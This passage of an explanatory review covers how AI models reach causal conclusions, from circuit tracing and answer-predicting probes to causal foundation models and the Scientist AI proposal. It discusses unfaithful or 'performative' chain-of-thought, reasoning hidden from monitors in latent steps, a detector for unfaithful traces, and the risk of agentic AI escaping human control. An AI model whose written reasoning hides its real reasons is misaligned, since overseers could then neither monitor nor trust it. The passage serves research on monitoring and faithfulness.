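Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit feature on a citation, where Claude predicts a publication year from a journal's volume number. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This shows that Claude uses the feature, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because both sums carry a 1 and the school method would also turn 95 into 98. Swapping in digits that don't carry, such as 2 + 1, would be more informative, because the school method would then give 83, whereas a separate estimate of roughly 92 should lead to 93. The graph is therefore stronger evidence against carrying than this swap.

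Parallel methods of addition may be common. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an addition module inside a model that works out 6 + 8 separately modulo 2, 5 and 10, then combines the results.

The reason Claude states can also be a cause of its answer. In another test, Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. It explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features that represent it were active before Claude answered. Suppressing those features changed Claude's top suggestion to decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile and gallbladder disorders that were the main alternative.

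These cases show that a mismatch can occur, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Even in those cases, their graphs capture only a small part of what the model computes.

### Answers that appear in activations before the text

Circuit tracing scales poorly to long reasoning traces. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a coarser method to find out how early in a trace one can tell which answer the model will give. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's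 final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations up to the cut. This kind of probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Simpler probes that read one token at a time did little better than guessing.
- In forced answering, the model itself had to choose an option immediately.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text up to the cut and named the answer it had reached, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one yet.

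Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the probe and forced answers are accurate but the text reader still finds no answer in the text. On MMLU, the probe and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

The researchers quantified this by plotting each method's accuracy against position in the trace, smoothing the curves and measuring their slopes over every 5% of the trace. The gap measure is the average difference between two methods' slopes. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a trace while the text reader's rises from 20% to 95%, the probe gains 0.10 and the reader gains 0.75, so the gap measure is about 0.65. It is zero if both gain accuracy at the same pace throughout.

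| Model and questions | Probe compared with text reader | Forced answers compared with text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's text therefore kept pace with its activations on the hard questions but not on the easy ones. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, where the gap between text and activations was still about half as large on hard questions as on easy ones. Its figures are also noisier because it writes fewer steps.

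The gap can be near zero even when the text doesn't reveal everything, because the measure compares slopes. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would give a gap of zero. Boppana and colleagues report that the probe and forced answers stayed ahead on GPQA-Diamond.

On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answers of large DeepSeek-R1 models earlier in the trace than those of small ones. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out step by step. So the trace for the same question may become less informative as models improve, which fits with METR's finding that traces are most informative when the model needs them.

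### Do visible changes of mind mean anything?

Reasoning traces often contain remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which could be stylistic habits. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They compared these labels with the probe's confidence, which they treat as a measure of the model's belief.

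In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces had 2.0 changes of mind per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others, so visible changes of mind do tend to accompany real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is stronger than these rates suggest.

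The timing is less consistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as elsewhere. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the text tended to change before the probe's prediction did. The results also depended heavily on window size. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but poor evidence of when its answer changed.

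In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. In another example, a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the text, and both the written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

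In the Python example, stopping the model at 90% confidence would have given the wrong answer, which is a reason for caution about the word "performative". A model can have a likely answer and still benefit from checking it. On MMLU, though, most of the checking made no difference. Stopping as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and using its prediction, kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy but used only 50% fewer tokens.

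### Why a probe can't show what the model used

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model used it to produce its answer. Suppose a model is given the hospital table and writes that the drug doesn't work because 58 is less than 72. Its activations will probably encode how many patients were severely ill, since the prompt included those numbers. A probe could read them out perfectly even if they had no effect on the answer.

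The distinction between association and intervention also applies to probes. A probe's accuracy measures how well activations predict something, but whether the model uses those activations depends on how its output would change if they changed. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, for example, a probe detected causal knowledge that Qwen-14B's answers did not express.

Editing activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, tests directly whether the model uses the information they encode. Forced answering tests this less directly but shows more than a probe can. It shows that the model could already produce its final answer when its reasoning was cut off, but not that the model would have ignored the rest of its reasoning if that reasoning had gone differently.

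A probe can also be too simple to find information that the model does use. The single-token probes in *Reasoning Theater* did little better than guessing, and someone who had tried only those might have concluded that the activations contained no information about the coming answer.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

Du and colleagues, whose restarting method doesn't need activations, also tested whether a reader could tell from the text which steps mattered. They restarted the model 50 times at each point. A step's "advantage" is how much it changes the chance of reaching the same final answer, and the geometry step that uncovered a wrong sign had an advantage of 0.42. They count a step as "consequential" if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed that chance by more than 0.1 in either direction.

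Most of the data came from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, run with their long-reasoning mode turned off. Each model answered 180 mathematics problems ten times each. In the main test, which used responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, only about 2% of steps were consequential. These steps were more common on hard problems. Nearly all responses to problems from the AIME, a difficult competition, had at least one, while responses to easier school problems had fewer. This agrees with the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

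Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate each step's advantage from the text. They also trained versions of the same models, called critics, on steps with known advantages. They scored both by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is high if a model ranks consequential steps above the rest. Even a perfect model could not reach 1, because the restarts give only estimates of the advantages, so they calculated a ceiling by checking how well half of the restarts predicted the results from the other half.

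| | Responses with a correct answer | Responses with an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained critics | 0.07–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |

The judges without special training did worse, and even the best scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped much more on incorrect responses. This may be partly because many of them went wrong at the step that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. On correct responses, the critics found little in the text that marked the important steps. This makes it hard to learn from a successful derivation which idea made it work.

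All the judges were language models, so human experts might do better. A low advantage also doesn't mean a step was unnecessary. If a model evaluates a logical expression and always works out the same part first, writing that part down doesn't change the chance of the right answer, so the advantage is zero. The model might still fail if someone replaced the step with a wrong one.

For the same reason, one of the paper's conclusions goes too far. With long reasoning turned on, the share of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues say that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the restarted model can still write out its reasoning, so the increase could also mean that it reliably solves the problems by reasoning. Forced answering would distinguish these explanations, because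 the model would have to answer without writing any more reasoning.

### A detector for unfaithful reasoning

If activations carry information that readers miss, a program might use them to flag unfaithful traces. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built such a detector, called VERITAS, which they published in October 2026. It first translates activations into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the network, the lens has a matrix J that estimates how a small change in that layer's activations, h, would affect the final layer at the current token and later ones. The translation is

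lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the matrix the model normally uses to score possible next words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of the words the activations make the model more likely to output, now or later.

The detector then works as follows:

1. Feed a question and a finished chain of thought into Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B, and record the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
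2. Take pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and compute the average difference between their activations. Do this separately for each layer and each fifth of the trace.
3. Use the lens to find the words that best match each difference. For faithful traces these "anchors" include "text", "provided" and "assess".
4. For a new trace, measure how strongly its activations match the anchors, where in the network and trace they match, and how the match changes from one part to the next.
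5. Give these measurements to a simple classifier, which estimates the probability that the trace is faithful.

The table shows the results with Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing scores 50%. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which received only the text. The ordinary probe used activations from the end of the trace.

| Questions | Text judge | Ordinary probe | VERITAS |
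|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (misleading hints) | 58.1% | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.1% | 55.9% | 76.8% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 64.1% |

VERITAS beat both methods on every set, though a stronger judge than Qwen2.5-7B might have narrowed the gap. It did worst on biomedicine, the set closest to scientific research. It also lost accuracy on unfamiliar material. A classifier trained on one of the last four sets and tested on another kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy. Since guessing gets 50%, the classifier lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

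A more basic problem with using VERITAS to study a model's computation is that the detector usually reads the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the trace. Most of the traces came from other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the activations came from Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B as they processed the text. Those activations can't contain anything the original model computed but left out of its text, so whatever distinguishes the faithful traces must be recoverable from the question and the words.

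The labels make this more plausible. In BonaFide, a trace that follows a hint counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, so a detector can succeed by recognising such acknowledgements. Expert annotators labelled the other four sets. VERITAS may be a good way to extract textual clues that a small judge misses. To show that activations expose hidden reasons, researchers would need to run VERITAS on the model that wrote each trace, while that model was writing it, and then edit the activations to confirm that they affected the answer.

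### Reasoning that never becomes text

Recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability improves as pretraining makes a model better at predicting text. The network's design can also affect this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post, notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly.

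Some experimental models replace the written steps with "latent" ones. A model called Coconut, for instance, feeds its final activations back in as the next input at each step instead of turning them into a word. This leaves no chain of thought to read, so any account of the intermediate steps has to come from activations.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, in versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B with six latent steps. They treated the steps as variables in a structural causal model. To find when an answer was present, they stopped the model after each step and made it answer. To find which steps the model used, they set one step's activations to zero, let the remaining steps run and counted how often the final answer changed.

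On common-sense questions, most of the correct answers the models ever reached were available within the first few steps, and zeroing any single step usually changed fewer than 10% of answers. On school arithmetic, later steps kept adding correct answers, and zeroing a step changed 10–20% of answers or more in several models. The effect varied from step to step and was often largest for the middle steps. So knowing when an answer first appears doesn't tell us which steps produced it.

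Both measures have weaknesses. A question counts as solved from the first step at which the right answer appears, even if that answer was a lucky guess that the model later abandoned. Setting activations to zero may put a model into a state that doesn't normally occur, so some answers may change because of general disruption rather than the loss of a particular piece of information.

Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one step affected later ones. In models that reasoned in text, each step mostly affected the next. In the latent models, early steps often affected much later ones without going through the steps in between. Even if researchers could translate every latent step into a sentence, reading the sentences in order would mislead them about which steps depended on which. An accurate explanation would also need to state those dependencies.

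## How can a model be trained on causal structure?

Researchers mostly train models on causal structure by simulation. They generate thousands or millions of structural causal models (SCMs), calculate what would happen under interventions, and train a model to predict the results. This has produced small networks that can estimate treatment effects from observational data, and language models that are better at working through a mechanism someone has described to them. But users still can't tell from a correct answer which causal assumptions it rests on.

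Binkyte and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit causality. In the explicit approach, developers put a causal graph or equations into the system, where a person can read them and dispute a causal link. In the implicit approach, developers choose data or a training objective that rewards causal behaviour, and the network learns whatever internal method earns the reward. For example, they could train a model on pairs of requests for recommendation letters that differ only in whether they use "he" or "she", and reward it for writing equivalent letters. The pairs imitate an intervention on gender, but the trained model contains no causal graph to inspect.

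### Training on millions of simulated systems

A causal foundation model takes a whole data set as input and estimates the effect of a treatment, with no further training on that data set. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, describe how developers train one:

1. Draw a random SCM from a "prior", a program that generates many kinds of graph, equation and noise.
2. Use it to generate observational data D, which list the characteristics, treatment and outcome of many simulated individuals.
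3. Replace the SCM's equation for the treatment with T = t, and calculate the outcome y for a new individual with characteristics x.
4. Show the network D, x and t, but not the SCM, and adjust its weights so that it gives y a higher probability.

The quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = E[−log q(y | do(t), x, D)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, q is the distribution it predicts, and E is the average over simulated SCMs, data sets and interventions. Real records can't replace the simulator, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without a treatment.

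Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained one of the first of these models, Do-PFN. It has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card. They tested it on six causal structures, with 100 simulated data sets for each. As a control, they trained a similar network, "Dont-PFN", on the same kinds of SCM to predict ordinary outcomes instead of the outcomes of interventions. Do-PFN predicted the outcomes of interventions significantly better, so its advantage came from the training objective and not just from seeing many simulated systems. Do-PFN did about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph.

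A model like this could correctly estimate from the hospital's records that the drug raises recovery by ten percentage points, but its output would include no explanation. Its computation might not contain any step that corresponds to adjusting for severity. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN may first infer the causal structure and then make the appropriate adjustment, but they leave this for future interpretability research to check. *DCD-PFN* (2026), which describes a model for causal discovery, calls the approach "black-box fitting".

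This matters in practice for the version of the hospital table where "severe" became "high blood pressure at the end of the study". The numbers are the same, but the drug now lowers recovery by 14 points. A network built on the assumption that every recorded characteristic came before the treatment would still output a gain of 10 points. Stith and colleagues cite Ham and colleagues, who studied errors that arise in this way and proposed a filter for such inputs.

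### The prior decides what the data can't

The two SCMs described earlier fit the same data on X and Y equally well, but setting X to 1 gives an average Y of 0.8 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. If a developer's prior generates each SCM half the time, a perfectly trained network would give each a probability of one half and predict an average of 0.4, which is wrong in both cases. If the prior generated "X causes Y" 90% of the time, the prediction would be 0.72. More rows of data would change neither prediction, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies.

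Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their training gives the best approximation on average over the simulated systems, which doesn't mean that every effect can be estimated. Their prior includes systems with unobserved confounders, so that the network learns to give a wide range of answers when the data don't determine the effect. In the test with an unobserved confounder, Do-PFN's ranges were wide and contained the true outcome about as often as they should. But the simulated confounders in that test resembled those in training, and a hospital can't know whether its own unrecorded confounders do too.

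Another model, CausalPFN, has a prior that contains only systems in which the recorded characteristics account for all the confounding. Its developers proved that its average prediction approaches the right value as the data grow, if the data determine the effect in the systems its prior covers. This guarantee doesn't apply if the hospital never recorded severity. The model's stated uncertainty wouldn't reflect the hidden confounding either, because its prior gives such confounding zero probability.

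Stith and colleagues compared three causal foundation models with standard methods on data about a job-training programme, using real participants' characteristics and simulated earnings. The table shows each method's error in estimating the average effect, as a share of the true effect, for two comparison groups. The T-learner, a standard method, fits one predictive model to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts the second model's predictions from the first's.

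| Method | Error, CPS group | Error, PSID group | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |

Do-PFN and CausalFM both underestimated the effect, with Do-PFN reporting only about an eighth of it. The test suits CausalPFN because the simulated earnings depend only on recorded characteristics, as its prior assumes. Cresswell is also one of CausalPFN's authors. Even so, the result shows that a model can do well on its developers' simulations but badly on data with more realistic characteristics.

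A prior can cause errors even when every confounder is recorded. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) drew 512 data sets of 10,000 rows from each of several models' priors and measured how strongly the recorded variables confounded the treatment. If a prior mostly generates weak confounding, a network trained on it will be biased toward estimates that assume weak confounding, and this bias may shrink very slowly or not at all as the data grow. In the hospital, such a network's estimate would tend to stay too close to the raw comparison, which is 24 points away from the truth.

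### Changing what the model can measure

Other measurements can sometimes reveal an effect despite hidden confounding. Suppose the hospital sends a reminder about the drug to randomly chosen doctors. If the reminder raises use of the drug by 20 percentage points and recovery by 2, and affects recovery in no other way, the drug's effect is 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 points. Using the reminder as an "instrument" in this way doesn't require measuring severity, but it assumes that the drug works as well for patients whose treatment the reminder changed as for other patients.

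Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, use this fact to build a fairer test. They simulate a system once, then show each model the same individuals with different variables visible: the confounder itself, an instrument, a variable that carries the treatment's whole effect, or two noisy measurements of the confounder. The true effect is the same in every view and can be worked out from each, so a change in accuracy must come from how the model uses the visible information.

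No causal foundation model was consistently best, and the rankings changed substantially between views. The researchers also altered the simulated mechanisms, sometimes changing the treatment's effect and sometimes leaving it the same. The models failed in both cases, each in its own way. Some estimates changed when the effect had not, and others didn't reflect a real change in the effect. Either error would make a model's answers to Woodward's what-if questions unreliable.

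A modular method was competitive with the causal foundation models and beat several of them. It uses TabPFN, a network trained only to predict, to estimate ordinary quantities such as the recovery rate among patients whose doctors got a reminder. An explicit formula then turns these into an estimate of the causal effect. Although TabPFN is as opaque as Do-PFN, a reader can see which formula the method used and dispute its assumptions. Someone has to choose the formula for each situation, and a wrong choice gives a wrong answer. When the data could only narrow the effect to an interval, TabPFN-based methods also came closest to the correct endpoints.

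Jung and colleagues tested the models on real data from randomised trials, but replaced the outcome with something measured before treatment began, such as a patient's immune-cell count before receiving an HIV drug. Treatment can't have changed an earlier measurement, so the true effect is zero for everyone. The method that came closest to zero varied from trial to trial.

### A network that also outputs a graph

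*A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) presents TabPFN-CFM, a model trained to give a causal graph as well as an effect. For each pair of variables, it estimates the probability that one directly causes the other, that one is a more distant cause of the other, and that a hidden variable confounds them. It also answers counterfactual questions. The model received the true graph half the time during training, so a user who knows the graph can supply it.

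The developers tested TabPFN-CFM on systems whose equations took a different mathematical form from those in training. Its average squared error on interventions was 0.765, compared with 0.966 for Do-PFN and 0.885 for the best standard method. Supplying the true graph lowered the error to 0.739. TabPFN-CFM also produced much better graphs than older methods. Given a randomly chosen real arrow and a randomly chosen absent one, it assigned the real arrow a higher probability about 89% of the time, compared with 69% for the best alternative. For hidden confounding, the figures were 83% and 56%. These results are good evidence that it copes with unfamiliar equations. However, its graphs can't contain feedback loops, which are common in biology and economics.

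One of the developers' examples shows how a mostly correct graph can still mislead. The system has an instrument Z, a treatment T, an outcome Y and a confounder U. The model gave the real arrow from T to Y a probability of 99.7%, but it gave 46% to an arrow from U to Z that doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues describe the predicted graph as closely matching the true one, and most of it does. But Z wouldn't be a valid instrument if U affected it, so a reader relying on this graph couldn't tell whether the instrumental variable calculation was valid.

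One part of TabPFN-CFM's network turns its activations into a graph and another turns them into an outcome. Nothing makes the two agree, so the graph isn't a record of how the model estimated the effect, either. On a real data set about smartphone sales, supplying the accepted graph slightly increased the model's error on interventions, from 0.455 to 0.463. The model's own graph is therefore best treated as a second prediction, which is easy to read and may be correct.

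### Teaching a language model the rules

Causal foundation models take tables of numbers as input. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried teaching the rules of causal reasoning directly to models that read text. One rule was transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The other was d-separation, a rule for using a graph to tell which variables are independent once the values of others are known. To make each training example, a program generates a graph, describes its arrows in words, adds a question and works out the answer. One example reads "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes."

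They trained a transformer with 67 million parameters from scratch on 175,000 such examples, so the answers couldn't have come from other training data. The training graphs were chains of three to six variables, some with a few arrows reversed. The test graphs were longer or had branches. On shuffled descriptions of nine-variable chains with some arrows reversed, the best versions got 76% right, compared with 90% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. A version trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forward got 61%, so varying the training examples made a large difference. On branching graphs with 12 variables, accuracy was at most 71%. The network generalized beyond its training examples, but became less reliable as the graphs grew less like them.

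The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Transitivity training raised its F1 score on Corr2Cause, a benchmark for inferring causes from correlations, from 18 to 37, while d-separation training raised it only to 20. This is odd because Corr2Cause depends heavily on the link between graphs and independence, which d-separation describes. The model may have become better at handling the question format and chains of claims without learning to infer a graph. On another benchmark, CLEAR, d-separation training raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 60% to 70%. These percentages appear to be based on 30 questions and, if so, the model answered only three more correctly.

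Even a model that applies these rules perfectly can be wrong about a real system. Transitivity can fail when effects cancel, as when a drug helps patients by one route and harms them equally by another. Vashishtha and colleagues assume that such cancellation doesn't occur and that there are no unobserved confounders. A model trained this way can state what follows from a set of causal arrows, but it can't tell whether an arrow is wrong or a variable is missing.

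### Learning from programs that simulate causes

Code is another way to generate causal problems with known answers. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) give a model a short program with a hidden input. In one program, the hidden input r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program received x = 16 and returned 19. What would it have returned for x = 10?

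To answer, a model must first infer the hidden input r, which has to be 3 because no other value gives 19. It then changes x to 10, keeps r the same, and runs the program again, which gives 3 − 10 = −7. Many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning leave nothing hidden, so a model can skip the first step. Leading models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did well when the researchers revealed r, but accuracy fell by 25 to 40% when they hid it.

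They then trained small Qwen models on programs with "if" statements in two ways. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning raised accuracy on similar programs by about 40%, but lowered it on programs with unfamiliar structures, such as loops. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised accuracy on unfamiliar programs to 1.5–2 times the original level. It also helped with word problems, such as one about an unseen service fee at an office party.

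In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models write the simulators too. GPT-5 starts with a program for one variable and adds others one at a time, checking after each addition that the program still runs and respects the causal graph. Most of the training programs have meaningless four-letter variable names, so knowledge of medicine or other subjects can't help. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-3B, tries to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The researchers keep only the solutions with correct answers, train the model on them, and move on to larger systems, from two variables up to eight.

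The table shows accuracy on new systems with up to ten variables. The test is strict because an answer has to give the value of every variable in the system.

| Model | Invented variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

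Training brought a very small model close to GPT-5.5 on invented systems. Only about half of the gain carried over to medical systems, where a slightly larger and newer model did better without this training. The skill also transferred from code to ordinary language. On medical systems described in words, a model trained on code did better than one trained on verbal descriptions, and training on both worked best. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved about as much from training on simulators it wrote itself as from training on GPT-5's.

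Astorga and colleagues supply the full SCM with every question, and their systems are mostly deterministic, so hidden confounders never arise. They don't arise in the programs with hidden inputs either, because the hidden input r affects the output but not x. These methods train a model to state the consequences of a mechanism, which is the step that failed when models tried to diagnose Gogleva and colleagues' simulated organisms. They don't train it to find the mechanism. They also reward only right answers, so the written steps go unchecked.

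### Turning a language model's claims into a graph

A language model's training text describes many mechanisms, so one could instead prompt the model for causal claims and assemble them into a graph. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, 2025) presents a system called DEMOCRITUS that does this. It prompts Qwen3-Next-80B to list subtopics of a subject, write causal questions about each one, and then make short causal statements. Another module turns each statement into a triple, such as (reduced rainfall, decreases, Indus river discharge), and joins triples that share a phrase. A network then places related phrases near one another on a map. One run turned 90,016 statements in nine fields into 57,390 relations among 54,514 concepts.

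The resulting graphs show what the language model tends to claim, which is useful to someone looking for hypotheses. Mahadevan says that DEMOCRITUS does not check these claims against data or experiments, and compares it to a tool for reviewing literature. The graphs are readable and may fairly summarize what Qwen writes, but nothing in the process ensures that they are correct.

The errors can enter at several points. A paper may describe a correlation in causal language, as many articles in the Pennsylvania study did. The language model may turn an indirect cause into a direct one, as the models in Kumar and colleagues' tests often did. The extraction step can then garble a correct statement. In *CauSim*, Qwen2.5-7B turned the scoring rules of a standard stroke assessment into a correct SCM in only 52 of 100 attempts, even when it worked one variable at a time. Joining claims makes an error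 more likely. If each arrow has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three arrows in a chain will be right only 51% of the time.

Some of the nodes aren't variables in the usual sense. One of Mahadevan's examples, from a graph about marketing, is a node for engagement that works better than one-off promotions because audiences are more invested and see the message repeatedly. The node already includes a comparison and two causes, so it isn't clear what setting it to a value would mean. Woodward's what-if test can't be applied without a clear intervention.

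Mahadevan's main example is the decline of the Indus Valley civilisation. He suggests that researchers could use the graph to see which mechanisms recur across sources. But every statement comes from the same language model, so a claim that appears fifty times may trace back to one popular article. The list of starting topics also included the long droughts that a recent study had proposed as the explanation, including a 164-year drought with 13% less rain. If the graph points to drought, that gives the study little independent support. A hidden confounder will appear in the graph only if someone has written about it, and a truly new mechanism will appear only through a lucky guess.

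### Language models as priors for causal discovery

A language model's claims can be used more cautiously, as a starting point for causal discovery from data. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how good a starting point they would be. The researchers took two expert-made graphs, one about the energy children with cerebral palsy use in walking and the other about how their gait changes after surgery. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash about each pair of variables, with and without passages from a collection of more than 2,500 papers. They left out the two papers that contained the expert graphs. The table shows F1 scores for the arrows.

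| Source of the graph | Energy use | Gait |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data alone, better of two methods | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with descriptions of the variables | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same model with the best literature search | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The language model's graphs matched the expert graphs far more closely than those from the data-only methods did. Adding literature improved the match for one graph but not the other, perhaps because a relevant paper may report only a correlation or an indirect effect. Even in the best case, more than a quarter of the proposed arrows were absent from the expert graph. The experts drew on clinical knowledge, so a model given the same literature could match their graphs even where they are wrong. Earlier researchers checked the expert graphs against patient data, but this check can't distinguish between graphs that imply the same correlations.

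Such claims could also serve as input to a causal foundation model. Stith and colleagues describe one, by Reuter's group, that accepts partial knowledge of which variables are upstream of others. They report that this knowledge improves the model's estimates considerably. A false claim from a language model would presumably make the estimates worse.

A false claim does more harm when the data cannot correct it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a graph after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that graph. Suppose a language model assigns a 90% prior probability to X causing Y in the earlier example, when in fact Y causes X. No number of observed pairs of values will change that probability. But if someone repeatedly sets X to 1 and the average of Y stays near 0, the probability soon falls towards zero.

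## What does the Scientist AI proposal promise about explanations?

Scientist AI is a proposed system whose answers would rest on causal theories that people can read and question. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit that he founded in Montreal in 2025. A user could ask why the system predicts that a drug will help and see the causal assumptions behind the answer. But a neural network would still calculate that answer, and the published designs don't guarantee that the displayed theory produced it.

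### A world model and an inference machine

The proposal's main aim is safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems with goals of their own could escape human control, and proposes a system that only explains and predicts. Its world model generates causal theories that could account for a set of observations, and gives each theory a probability. Its inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Ideally, it averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by the theory's probability.

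Scientist AI has two parts because describing how something works can take far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on about a page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. The equations that govern molecules are short too, but predicting a molecule's properties from them can require simulations that use a great deal of computing power. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to learn the theories from real data, use them to simulate as many examples as computing power allows, and train the inference machine on the results.

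Ordinary language models have no such division. They learn to continue text directly, and nothing in that training requires them to separate their knowledge into causes and effects. The text also doesn't come with a correct account of why it was written. An article claiming that a supplement prevents colds might have been written because the supplement works, because the author misread a correlation, or because the manufacturer paid for it. Bengio and colleagues accept that language models may be good at proposing hypotheses, since people often write about causes. Their point is about how developers build these models, so a network could still have learned causal knowledge that researchers can partly trace, as Anthropic's researchers did with Dallas and Texas.

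A language model also assigns its probabilities to words. "The drug works" and "the treatment is effective" can both be unlikely continuations of a text, even if both are almost certainly true, because probability is divided among all the possible phrasings. The inference machine would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true. Such probabilities can be multiplied along an argument. If one step has a 90% chance of being true, and the next has an 80% chance given the first, there is a 72% chance that both are true.

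### Weighing two theories

The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The first factor is the prior, which halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the observations if the theory is true.

Suppose every catalyst a laboratory has tried was both acidic and wide-pored, and most of them worked. One theory is that acidity makes them work, and another is that wide pores do. Both fit the results equally well, but the acidity theory takes 10 bits to write and the pore theory takes 13. (Real theories are much longer, but only the difference matters here.) The acidity theory is therefore 2³ = 8 times as probable, so its weight is 8/9 and the pore theory's is 1/9.

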